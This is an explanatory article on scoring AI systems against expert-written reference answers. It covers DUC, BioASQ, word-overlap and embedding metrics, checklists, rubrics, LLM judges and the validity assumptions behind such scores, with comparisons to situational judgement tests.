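# Scoring AI systems against expert-written ideal answers: what the score measures and where it fails

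## What does it mean to score an AI system against an expert's ideal answer?

In reference-based evaluation, experts write good answers before the test, and testers score each AI system by how well its output matches those answers. Research competitions have used the method for more than twenty years, at first for programs that summarise news and later for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

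A test of this kind is a collection of items, each consisting of a question or task and any material that comes with it, such as a set of articles to read. For each item, an expert, meaning someone whose training or practice qualifies them to answer it, writes or approves a reference answer that the testers treat as ideal when they score. The reference answers together make up the reference baseline. Organisers send every entrant the same items, score all the outputs by one rule, and combine the item scores into a figure for each system, which determines its ranking. When teams enter their own systems in such a competition, researchers call it a shared task.

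Developers score AI systems against expert answers largely for practical reasons. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts can label a set of transactions once, as fraudulent or not, instead of reviewing every later prediction. Developers can then compare any number of models with those labels. They also judge every model by the same standard, which would be hard to guarantee if different specialists read the outputs on different days.

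### An invented item: the tenant's deposit

In an invented test item, a tenant has moved out, the landlord has kept the deposit, and the tenant asks what to do. A housing lawyer's reference answer makes four points: ask the landlord in writing for itemised deductions, know the legal deadline for returning a deposit, keep photographs of the flat, and use the small claims court if the landlord still refuses.

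Two systems reply. Answer A makes the first three points clearly, then adds the false legal claim that the police will recover the money once the deadline has passed. Answer B is a single question about where the tenant lives.

Answer A makes three of the reference's four points, and Answer B makes none. But Answer A also includes a false statement, and a tenant who trusted it might wait for the police and never file a claim. Answer B hasn't helped the tenant yet, but deposit deadlines differ from place to place, and a lawyer meeting the tenant in person could well begin with the same question. Whether the false statement lowers Answer A's score depends on the scoring rule, because a rule that only counts the reference's points doesn't penalize errors outside them.

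### One right answer, or one good answer among many

Some questions have a single answer that anyone can check. BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines*, the rules of a yearly biomedical competition, include a sample question about which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis. An expert writes down the Epstein–Barr virus, and the score depends on whether the system named it. Because one thing may have several names, the expert also has to list synonyms. In one example from the guidelines, the reference answer includes both "influenza" and "grippe", so a system earns the same credit for either.

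The tenant's question is open-ended, and as Huyen points out, such a task has too many possible correct responses for anyone to list them all for comparison. A second housing lawyer might have told the tenant to find the move-in inspection report, or to send a formal letter before going to court, and might have left out the photographs. Both lawyers' answers could be good, but a system whose answer closely matched one would match the other less closely.

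So "ideal" means correct in the virus case, but in the deposit case it means that the testers picked one good answer and agreed to score others by how close they come to it, without establishing that no better one exists.

### Search engines, summaries and translations

Much of the procedure was developed in evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) tests search systems, and from the late 1990s it also helped research on question answering. The question-answering track at first dealt mostly with short factual questions (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015, *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering*).

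TREC evaluates search itself without a reference answer, so nobody has to specify the relevant documents in advance. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a track on searching foreign-language documents. Pairs of NIST assessors wrote 92 topics in English, and teams submitted ranked lists of documents. The organisers pooled the top results from all the teams, and assessors then judged their relevance, making an average of 700 judgments per topic for the Chinese news collection.

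That approach suits documents, which stay the same whichever system finds them, but not summaries, because every system writes a new text. *The DUC Summarization Evaluations* (Harman and Over, 2002) reports that NIST launched a separate effort for summaries in 2001, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to NIST's *DUC-2001 schedule*, 25 groups signed up and 15 sets of summaries were submitted for judging.

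*Introduction to DUC-2002* (Over and Liggett, 2002) describes the second year's method. NIST's analysts assembled 60 sets of about ten news articles each, on subjects such as a hurricane or the life of Margaret Thatcher. A human summariser condensed each set into 200 words for an adult newspaper reader, then halved its length twice. NIST used this human summary as the reference and called it the model. To score a competing summary, an assessor took each clause-sized unit of the model, marked every sentence in the competing summary that conveyed at least some of the same facts, and estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences expressed, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The summary's coverage was the average over all units.

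For 62 per cent of the model units, assessors found no matching content in the summaries written by 2002 software. When NIST ran summaries by a second human writer through the same comparison, the figure was still about 42 per cent. Over and Liggett attributed the gaps to real differences in content, and found that the sentences that matched nothing in the model were rarely off the subject. Two competent people had read the same articles and kept to the same word limit, but chosen different facts. We should therefore expect even a perfectly acceptable summary to differ a good deal from the model.

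The comparison could still separate good summaries from bad ones in the aggregate. *DUC in context*, a review of the evaluations from 2001 to 2006, notes that most human summaries scored clearly higher than most automatic ones, but most automatic summaries did not differ significantly from each other.

Machine translation is also scored this way. A professional translator translates the test text, and the organisers of the shared task compare each system's version with that translation. The same difficulty arises, because two translators seldom word a long sentence identically.

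### BioASQ: an exact answer and an ideal answer

BioASQ is useful to study because its experts write both sorts of answer to the same question. It started with European Union funding, and it awards money and other prizes to the best systems. In its first competition, in 2013, Tsatsaronis and colleagues counted three teams in the question-answering task, with 282 test questions. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports 280 new questions, 45 teams and 821 submissions for the fourteenth and latest edition.

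BioASQ questions come in four types: yes/no, factoid (the answer is a single name or number), list and summary. One sample question in the guidelines is whether rheumatoid arthritis is more common in men or women. The exact answer is "Women", and the ideal answer is a sentence adding that women also have a more aggressive form of the disease and a poorer long-term outcome. Summary questions have only an ideal answer. A system's ideal answer can be up to 200 words long, and BioASQ describes it as an approximation of the short text a biomedical expert would write.

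*BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts produce the reference answers. An expert starts with a question from their own work, searches the medical literature, selects articles and marks the passages that bear on the answer. If there is too little material, the expert searches again, and drops the question if that fails. The expert then writes an exact answer, with as many synonyms as they can supply, and an ideal answer, which is one paragraph for readers in the same field. Both must rest on the marked passages, not on personal experience. The guidelines also tell experts to avoid questions that are controversial or have no clear answer in the literature.

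This last instruction probably matters a great deal. In the early years the organisers gave a small subset of questions to a second expert. The two experts chose quite different articles and passages, with an overlap score below 50 per cent, but gave each other's ideal answers high marks. Krithara and colleagues conclude that experts reach the same or very similar answers from different sources. That is a much better result than NIST had with its summaries. But someone answering a settled biomedical question has far fewer choices to make than someone summarising ten articles on a hurricane, and the organisers had screened out the disputed questions beforehand.

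A program checks the exact answers, and the expert who wrote the question marks the ideal answers. The expert sees the reference at the top of the screen and marks each system from 1 to 5 on whether its answer includes the necessary information, leaves out irrelevant information, avoids repetition and reads well. While marking, the expert may also improve the reference with material that the systems found. The reference therefore keeps changing after the systems have answered, so the published 2026 scores are preliminary.

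With that reservation, the scores show that question type affects how well a ranking separates systems. When systems received the experts' selected articles and passages, the best of them made no mistakes on yes/no questions in any of the four batches, so these questions can no longer separate the leaders. The best scores ranged from 0.400 to 0.588 on factoid questions and from 0.361 to 0.654 on list questions, where 1 is perfect. Some of that shortfall may disappear once the experts add synonyms and further correct entries.

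In 2026, the best systems' score for finding the relevant passages averaged about 0.095, against 0.244 in the preliminary results a year earlier. Nentidis and colleagues suggest the drop may be linked to new experts, who wrote 64 per cent of the questions and had no earlier questions for systems to train on. They did not test this, and the new questions may have been harder. If their explanation is right, systems had been learning the habits of particular experts as well as the subject.

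An expert can also approve an answer without writing it. In Synergy, a companion task, BioASQ's experts ask questions about developing topics before anyone knows whether the literature contains an answer, and systems and experts exchange material over four rounds. For 48 of the 66 questions in 2026, the experts judged at least one system's ideal answer good enough to serve as the reference.

### How a panel writes a reference baseline

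In BioASQ, one expert is at first responsible for each reference answer, but a panel can share the work. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel procedure for 62 open questions on reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. Someone with at least five years of relevant professional experience drafted each answer, and at least two other experts reviewed it for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If they disagreed, they discussed and revised the text until all of them accepted that it held the essential content of a high-quality response. Finally, the team edited the answers to a target of 150–400 words and a plain expository style, without bullet points or headings, so that no reference would resemble a particular chatbot's typical layout.

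Forty-seven volunteers from various professions put the questions to ten systems and rated every response against the reference from 1 to 5, giving 29,140 ratings. A 5 meant that the response captured all key elements of the reference, and a 1 meant that it was irrelevant, incorrect or a refusal. On the tenant item, Answer A would probably get a 3, the score for partly correct responses with significant omissions or inaccuracies. Answer B would score at or near 1.

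Aledhari and colleagues call the distance from the reference "response drift" and express it as a percentage, where 0 means complete faithfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash scored 49 per cent. The other eight systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, scored between 78 and 81 per cent, which corresponds to an average rating just under 2, or "mostly unfaithful".

A correct solution could score badly if it took a different route from the panel's answer or stressed other points, so those figures are not error rates. The volunteers pasted in only the question, which gave the systems no other indication of the length or emphasis the panel had chosen. The eight systems drifted by 76 to 80 per cent even on the mathematics questions, yet the same paper notes that several current models exceed 90 per cent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

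The team checked whether raters had merely rewarded a familiar style. All the references shared one style, yet the gap between the two leading systems and the rest ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points depending on the question, so style is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The check does not cover the choice of content. A reference on the tenant's deposit can be neutral in tone and still name four steps where another lawyer would have named four different ones.

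Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that "a single expert reference cannot capture the full space of acceptable answers." Review by several experts makes a reference less likely to contain a mistake or one person's quirk, but the panel still produces only one text. Aledhari and colleagues recommend that future studies rate each response against several valid references, which would help distinguish poor answers from good ones that differ from the panel's.

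## How does the comparison turn an answer into a score?

A scoring rule takes a system's output and the reference answer and returns a number. Older rules count the words that the two texts share. Newer ones compare the texts' overall meaning or the separate points they make, or have another language model do the comparison. Each rule fails to detect different things, so the same pair of texts can get very different scores under different rules.

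### Shared words

Two word-counting rules became standard: BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, which Lin published in 2004 for summaries. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE measures how much of the reference turns up in the output:

ROUGE-n = n-grams in the reference that also occur in the output ÷ all n-grams in the reference

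BLEU works in the other direction. It takes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for runs of one, two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by producing only a few words that are likely to match the reference. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it equals e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output.

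Suppose the housing lawyer's first point is "Ask the landlord in writing for itemised deductions." A system replies, "Write to the landlord and request an itemised list of deductions." The advice is the same, but the reply contains only four of the reference's eight words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.5. It contains one of the reference's seven pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-2 is 0.14. BLEU is zero because no run of three words matches. If the system instead repeated the lawyer's sentence with "never" in front, the advice would be the opposite, yet ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 would both be 1 and BLEU would be 0.86.

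Testers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where one zero has less effect, and they can supply several reference translations to allow for different wording. Neither precaution makes BLEU account for how much the word "never" changes a sentence's meaning.

### Similar meaning

Embedding models cope better with paraphrase. Such a model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the output's vector u and the reference's vector v:

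similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. "Ask" and "request" now count as close. But one vector represents the whole answer, so a single false sentence on the right subject may hardly change it. For example, Answer A's claim about the police concerns deposits, deadlines and getting money back, as does the reference.

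In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well these rules distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with long reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing chatbot test. Six language models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Each response received three human judgments, and graders had to mark it incorrect if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14 per cent of cases without a clear verdict and built 604 pairs from the rest, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. A rule succeeded on a pair if it gave the correct answer the higher score.

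The study reports the results as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the rule and the graders agree, and pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. BLEU reached 0.15 and ROUGE 0.26, and five embedding models ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. If chance gives the right choice half the time, BLEU picked the correct answer in about 58 per cent of pairs and the best embedding model in about 68 per cent. These are poor results for questions with definite answers, especially since every rule had a correct expert reference to work from.

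### The expert's points, one by one

NIST's assessors, who went through each model summary clause by clause, were already scoring content instead of wording. A checklist simplifies their method to a yes or no for each point:

checklist recall = reference points present in the output ÷ all points in the reference

On the tenant item, Answer A scores 3/4 and Answer B scores 0/4. Answer A's false claim about the police does not lower its score. The points also count equally, although a lawyer might think the legal deadline matters far more than the photographs.

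*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) applies checklists to long professional documents. Its 1,050 samples cover 11 tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note, and each comes with a human-written reference. For each task, experts designed or validated a list of items a good document must contain. For example, a case summary for lawyers must identify the cause of action (the legal ground for the claim), its basis in statute or the constitution, and the remedy the claimant wants.

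To score an output, a language model first goes through the reference and extracts everything it contains on each item, or returns "N/A" if there is nothing. For most tasks GPT-4o did this, and a cheaper model, Qwen2.5-72B, did the same for the system's output. GPT-4o then compared the two entries for each item in both directions:

recall = items where the output's entry contains the content of the reference's entry ÷ all items

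precision = items where the reference's entry contains the content of the output's entry ÷ all items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either part is low, so a system can't gain much by writing down everything it knows.

The two-way comparison can catch some errors that plain recall misses. Suppose the tenant's checklist had an item for what to do if the landlord still refuses, and the reference's entry was the small claims court while Answer A's was the police. Neither entry contains the other, so Answer A would lose the item on precision as well as recall. But a false statement that belongs under no item would be dropped at the extraction step and would not lower the score. Precision can also penalise good advice. If a system added the move-in inspection report to its entry on evidence, the reference's entry, which has only the photographs, would no longer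 contain the system's entry, and the system would lose the item on precision.

The best of the 11 models that Ruan and colleagues tested averaged an F1 of 26.8 per cent. The models produced content for more than 67 per cent of the required items, so much of the shortfall came from content that didn't match the reference. The strict scoring rule may also have contributed, because each comparison is a yes or no, and an entry with four of the reference's five facts could still fail. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

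The extraction step seems reliable. On legal summaries and clinical notes, GPT-4o's extracts from the references scored over 90 per cent for faithfulness and coverage. For the comparison step, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash repeat GPT-4o's marking on four tasks, and the two models agreed closely, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.89. Lawyers or doctors might mark the same entries differently.

### Points for and against

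A rubric lets testers give the points different weights, subtract for errors and reward things that the reference doesn't contain:

rubric score = sum of the points for every criterion the output meets, with penalties as negative points ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose the written request and the deadline are worth 3 points each, the photographs and the small claims court are worth 2 each, and a false legal claim subtracts 4. Answer A earns 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and loses 4, so it scores 4/10. Answer B scores 0/10. Then a second lawyer reads the rubric and adds 3 points for asking where the tenant lives, because the deadline depends on it. The total available rises to 13. Answer A now scores 4/13, and Answer B scores 3/13.

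| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist recall | 3/4 (75%) | 0/4 (0%) |
| Rubric with a penalty for a false legal claim | 4/10 (40%) | 0/10 (0%) |
| The same rubric, plus 3 points for asking where the tenant lives | 4/13 (31%) | 3/13 (23%) |

Answer A's lead shrinks from 75 percentage points to 8, though neither answer has changed. If the penalty for the false claim were 5 points, the two would tie, and if it were 6, Answer B would win. Someone has to choose the penalty, and for this item that choice determines which answer ranks higher. A rubric also gives no credit for good advice that its writers didn't think of, such as finding the inspection report.

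### A language model as the judge

Someone still has to decide whether an output makes a given point or meets a given criterion. Testers increasingly leave this to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. The judge can also grade the whole answer in one go. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this as

v = LLM(q, r, c)

where q is the question, r the reference, c the system's answer and v the verdict. Unlike the earlier rules, this one has no fixed arithmetic behind it. The testers write instructions, and the judge replies with a mark.

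*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, guards against erratic marking in two ways. Three language models from different developers grade each essay, with the case and its reference solution in the prompt, and the essay's score is the median of their marks, so one unusually harsh or lenient judge has little effect. As a check, the judges also grade the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If they grade properly, the reference solution should score near the top of the scale and the solution to the different case near the bottom.

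Krumdick and colleagues tested how much the reference contributes. Five of their six models acted as judges on the 604 pairs. Each judge worked with no reference, with an answer it had written itself, or with the human-written reference. The team then separated the questions that the judge had answered correctly as a test-taker from those it had got wrong. GPT-4o's kappas were:

| Reference in the judge's prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had got wrong |
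|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The human reference improved GPT-4o's grading modestly on questions it could answer, and from poor to good on questions it couldn't. On the latter, GPT-4o graded worse with its own answer as the reference than with no reference. The other four judges also agreed more closely with the graders when they had the human reference, on both kinds of question. The reference could even make up for using a weaker judge. When marking single responses as correct or incorrect, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with the human reference, against 0.47 for GPT-4o without a reference.

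Who wrote the reference matters less. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct.

However, the human graders had the same references, and their guidelines told them to grade as if the reference were correct. Some of the agreement between judge and grader may therefore reflect their use of the same text. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in part of the study by using mathematics problems on which a program can check whether two expressions are equal. Agreement with the program was measured by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek V3, a large model, reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters,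 roughly 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 with the reference.

Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the judge's task. A judge without a reference has to work out whether an answer is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem, while a judge with a reference only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems agreed with the program far less, at 0.26, mostly because the tested model could pick the right option without being able to produce the answer.

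The team then used two sets of academic questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, with answers in ordinary language. People graded 800 responses from each set. Recent models that were given the reference answer agreed with these graders about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini did worse without the reference answer, and in more than 80 per cent of their mistakes they accepted a wrong answer.

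Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in experiments covering three languages. Adding the reference to the prompt changed 85 per cent of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in the most extreme setting. A comparison with a sample of human judgments suggested that adding the reference generally improved the verdicts.

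### Questions with more than one good answer

Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have a single correct answer, which removed more than half of their two academic sets. They say their results don't extend to questions with several correct answers, and that tasks such as translation and summarisation may need other methods. They also didn't test whether a system could fool the judge with a vague answer or by listing several possibilities.

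An answer that agrees with the reference can still fail because it is less specific. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared an LLM judge that had a reference answer with human raters who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8 per cent that the raters had accepted, and accepted only 0.9 per cent that they had rejected. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less detailed than the official answer. The judge was too strict in this study, although judges tend to be too generous when they have no reference.

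In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave judges the harder job of deciding which of two paragraph-length answers is better. The dataset has 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions in English and Chinese. The Chinese questions come from practice and entrance exams, with reference answers by teachers and professors. The English questions come from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with top-ranked replies reviewed by experts as references. Annotators identified the key information in the reference, then chose the answer that covered more of it or declared a tie. Fan and colleagues deliberately paired answers of similar quality, such as exam answers with close marks.

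Three further annotators with doctorates matched the original choices 79.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 52.6 per cent for ROUGE, 53.3 per cent for BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, and 47.7 per cent for a rule based only on length. The language models were all given the reference answer. The best one in the main comparison, o1-mini, reached 60.9 per cent, and GPT-5 reached 62.5 per cent in an additional test.

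The judge models rarely recognised a tie. Of the pairs that people had called equal, the best model agreed on 9.2 per cent in English and 14.6 per cent in Chinese. Fan and colleagues read through the outputs of two judges and found that the most common faults were failing to identify the key points in an answer and not penalising irrelevant or incorrect information.

These judges did much worse than the ones in the mathematics experiment, probably because they had to do more than decide whether two expressions are equal. Two decent paragraphs may each cover a different part of the reference, and the judge has to weigh those parts against each other. Training can improve this skill. One small model went from 53.3 to 68.6 per cent on the English comparisons after Fan and colleagues changed its instructions and trained it further. Newer judges may also do better.

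On some tasks, a reference can make the judge worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked language models to find errors in other models' outputs and varied what material the judges saw. For news summaries, giving the judge the original article raised precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82 per cent of that gain. A judge given only the reference did no better than one given neither the reference nor the article. The reference did help on questions with a single answer.

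The likely reason is that a judge with one good summary in its prompt may treat a legitimate difference from it as an error. NIST saw such differences in 2002, when its second human summariser chose different facts from the first. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and most of the numerical predictions they drew from their theory failed. The result on summaries is a measurement that doesn't depend on the theory, but it needs repeating elsewhere.

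### Passing on the reference's mistakes

Krumdick and colleagues told their judges, "The reference answer is always correct." To test what happens when it is wrong, people edited the references so that each kept its style but reached a wrong final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges began to reject correct answers, and their overall agreement with human graders, who had worked from the correct references, fell to a kappa of 0.21. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with the reference answer to an unrelated question.

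If the lawyer's reference in the tenant item gave an out-of-date deadline, a judge that followed it would award the point to a system that gave the old deadline instead of one that gave the current deadline. Published references can contain mistakes too. Krumdick and colleagues had to correct 15 of the 40 that came with their MT-Bench questions.

Judges don't always follow the reference. One of the altered references confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o noted the inaccuracies and marked the correct answer as correct anyway. Lee and colleagues tested this behaviour with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced the reference with another name or term, such as a different person's name on a "who" question, and counted how often each judge's verdict agreed with the reference it was given. On one set, the replacement lowered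 GPT-4o's agreement from 96.5 to 59.3 per cent, but GPT-5's only from 98.4 to 95.7 per cent. GPT-5 strayed from the reference more when the replacement made no sense as an answer, such as a city on a "who" question, but still much less than GPT-4o.

Accuracy barely fell when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. The judges could evidently make the comparison, and they departed from the reference mainly when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

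Lee and colleagues count this as a failure, and for some tests it is, because facts change and a judge should be able to apply a reference that is newer than its training data. But when the expert has made a mistake, a judge that doesn't follow the reference protects systems that answered correctly. A judge that followed the reference as closely as GPT-5 did in these experiments would pass nearly all such mistakes into the scores. The protection is also weakest where testers most need it, on questions the judge can't answer itself, because a judge can overrule a wrong reference only if it knows the right answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges depend on the reference most on those questions.

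## What must be true for a match with the expert to mean a good answer?

Even if a judge compared every answer with its reference perfectly, the score would only measure how close the two texts are. People who use the score usually want to know something else, such as which system would give tenants better advice. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity to assess how well tests measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, and defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the quality of interest.

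Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, explains how to examine such a claim. The tester writes out the argument from the test taker's performance to the conclusion, including each inference and its assumptions. Others can then look for missing steps and judge whether the assumptions are plausible. Kane treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not of the test itself, and a more ambitious interpretation needs more support. The claim "this system gives good housing advice" therefore needs much more support than "Answer A made three of the lawyer's four points", which needs little beyond an accurate comparison.

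In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns: what a score means, and whether people should use the test for a given purpose. A city council could accept that a system gives good housing advice and still decide not to offer it to tenants because of cost or privacy. Better evidence about what the score means wouldn't resolve those concerns.

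### From "close to the reference" to "good in use"

To read a close match as a sign of a good answer, a tester has to assume six things.

1. A best answer exists, or at least all good answers closely resemble one another. This holds for the virus that causes infectious mononucleosis. It fails when the answer depends on what the person wants. A tenant who needs the landlord's recommendation for the next flat may sensibly accept a deduction that another tenant would take to court.

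2. The chosen expert can write that answer. A housing lawyer can probably do so for deposits in the place where she practises, but her answer is less dependable on another country's law. Huyen adds that AI can surpass human experts at some tasks, and their answers then stop being a gold standard.

3. Distance from the reference tracks loss of quality. This is plausible for the details that the law requires in a formal notice, where each omission could make the notice invalid. It fails for a prescription. Changing 5 milligrams to 50 adds one character and could kill the patient, while rewording every other sentence might do no harm.

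4. The prompt contains what the answer depends on. A translator with a complete news report usually has enough to work from. The tenant's question leaves out the place, and the deadline depends on it.

5. The items represent the work. If a housing charity draws its test questions at random from last year's calls, the scores are decent evidence of how a system would handle this year's. Bean and colleagues describe a case where the assumption fails. AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on its problems wouldn't predict success with larger numbers.

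6. The answer stays right over time. The product of two numbers won't change. A legal deadline can change whenever the legislature amends the law, and the reference is then out of date.

A match with the expert's answer indicates a good answer only if all six assumptions hold. If each held for 90 per cent of the items, independently of the others, all six would hold for only about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). In practice the failures probably cluster on the same difficult items, so all six would hold for more of the test than that. But meeting one assumption well doesn't make up for failing another. Even the best lawyer, for example, can't write the right deadline into the reference without knowing where the tenant lives.

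### Correctness, convention, resemblance or help

A perfectly consistent score can still measure something other than what the tester intended. It might reflect whether the answer is correct, follows the conventions of the expert's profession, resembles one writer's work, or helps the person who asked.

Answers that follow expert advice are often also correct and useful, but not always. Lawyers may advise sending a formal letter first, even if phoning the landlord would get the tenant's money back sooner. An answer can also be correct in every detail but useless to a tenant who can't follow the legal language. The score alone doesn't show which of these qualities it reflects, so the tester needs further evidence.

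| What the score might measure | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Check each claim against a source independent of the expert, such as the statute. Answers with more errors should score lower. |
| Conformity with a professional norm | Score the same answers against references by several lawyers, then by people outside the profession, such as experienced tenants. The ranking should hold among the lawyers and change with the outsiders. |
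| Resemblance to one writer | Score the same answers against a reference by a second, equally qualified lawyer. The ranking should change. |
| Effect on the person helped | Give different answers to tenants at random and record who recovers the deposit. Tenants with higher-scoring answers should do better. |

Some of these checks take much longer than others. A second reference takes a lawyer perhaps an hour, while a trial with real tenants could take months. BioASQ's organisers suggested that new experts caused the 2026 drop in passage-finding scores. They could test this with one of the quicker checks, by having the old and new experts mark passages for the same questions and seeing whether systems matched the old experts more closely.

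### Situational judgement tests

Personnel psychologists have long had the same problem with tests for people. In a situational judgement test, a candidate reads about a difficult situation at work and several possible actions, then rates each action or picks the best and worst. Such situations rarely have one indisputably right response, so the developers have to decide which responses earn credit and list them in a key.

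Scores on the tests are somewhat related to job performance. *Literature Summary* (Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy, 2019), a review for the US Air Force, cites a pooled analysis of 118 results covering 24,756 people. The analysis estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Almost all of the studies tested people who already had the job, so they don't show how well the tests work on applicants.

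Most developers use an expert key, which they build by asking experienced people to judge the actions. Sullivan and colleagues recommend at least 15 experts for each item. According to *The Development of a Hybrid Scoring Key for a Situational Judgment Test* (Findlay, 2007), developers commonly keep an item only if 75 per cent of the experts agree, and they can expect about a quarter of items to fail. The items that remain are more likely than the dropped ones to have a best answer that any candidate would recognise as the respectable thing to do.

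A consensus key treats the test takers' most common or average response as correct. It's useful when nobody clearly counts as an expert, but it can penalise people who know better than the majority. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* reports that the developers of an emotional-intelligence test first favoured a general consensus. They recommended a consensus of experts after critics argued that a general one might miss people unusually good at understanding emotions.

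To build an empirical key, developers compare the responses of people whom supervisors rate highly with those of people they rate poorly, and give credit for the actions that distinguish the two groups. An action can therefore earn credit even if no expert would have chosen it. But the method needs trustworthy performance ratings, and a key that fits one group may fit another badly. In a comparison that Findlay describes, only one of six ways of building such a key kept its accuracy with new people.

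### What happened when researchers changed the key

In *Scoring situational judgment tests*, Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues built 11 scoring keys for a single video-based leadership test. Findlay reports that when they applied the keys to the answers of 181 university supervisors, the correlation between scores and measures of leadership ranged from −0.03 to 0.32. Only three keys had a statistically significant relation to leadership: an empirical key, an expert key, and one that combined an empirical key with a theory of leadership. Every key scored the same answers, so a tester who picked a poor key could have concluded that the test itself was worthless.

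Findlay also describes Ostroff's study of a two-day course for educators. An empirical key showed that the course had improved their judgement, but a key from 13 experts showed no effect. It's hard to say which key was right. Supervisors' ratings had shown no improvement either, even though the empirical key was built from supervisors' ratings.

In studies that compared experts with laypeople, the two groups' judgements correlated strongly. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2016), in *Scoring method of a Situational Judgment Test*, gave a test of integrity to 931 medical school applicants. The applicants' average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of 16 experts, who all taught professionalism to medical students, though most weren't doctors. *Crowdsourcing expertise* found correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 between expert keys and keys from online workers on three tests. Individual workers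 were less reliable, especially on specialised material. *Can you crowdsource expertise?*, from the same project, reports that their ratings were consistent with the experts' in 61 per cent of cases on a medical test, against 80 and 85 per cent on military and communication tests.

Two studies suggest that expertise helps a scoring key predict performance. Motowidlo and Beier (2010), in *Differentiating Specific Job Knowledge From Implicit Trait Policies in Procedural Knowledge*, found that expert and undergraduate keys were both related to supervisors' ratings of managers, but the expert key accounted for differences in performance that the undergraduate key didn't. Martin-Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, followed 350 people for a year with a test of cross-cultural competence. The key from highly experienced experts predicted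 performance better than keys from online novices or ordinary job holders, although the researchers describe this as only "some support" for using such experts.

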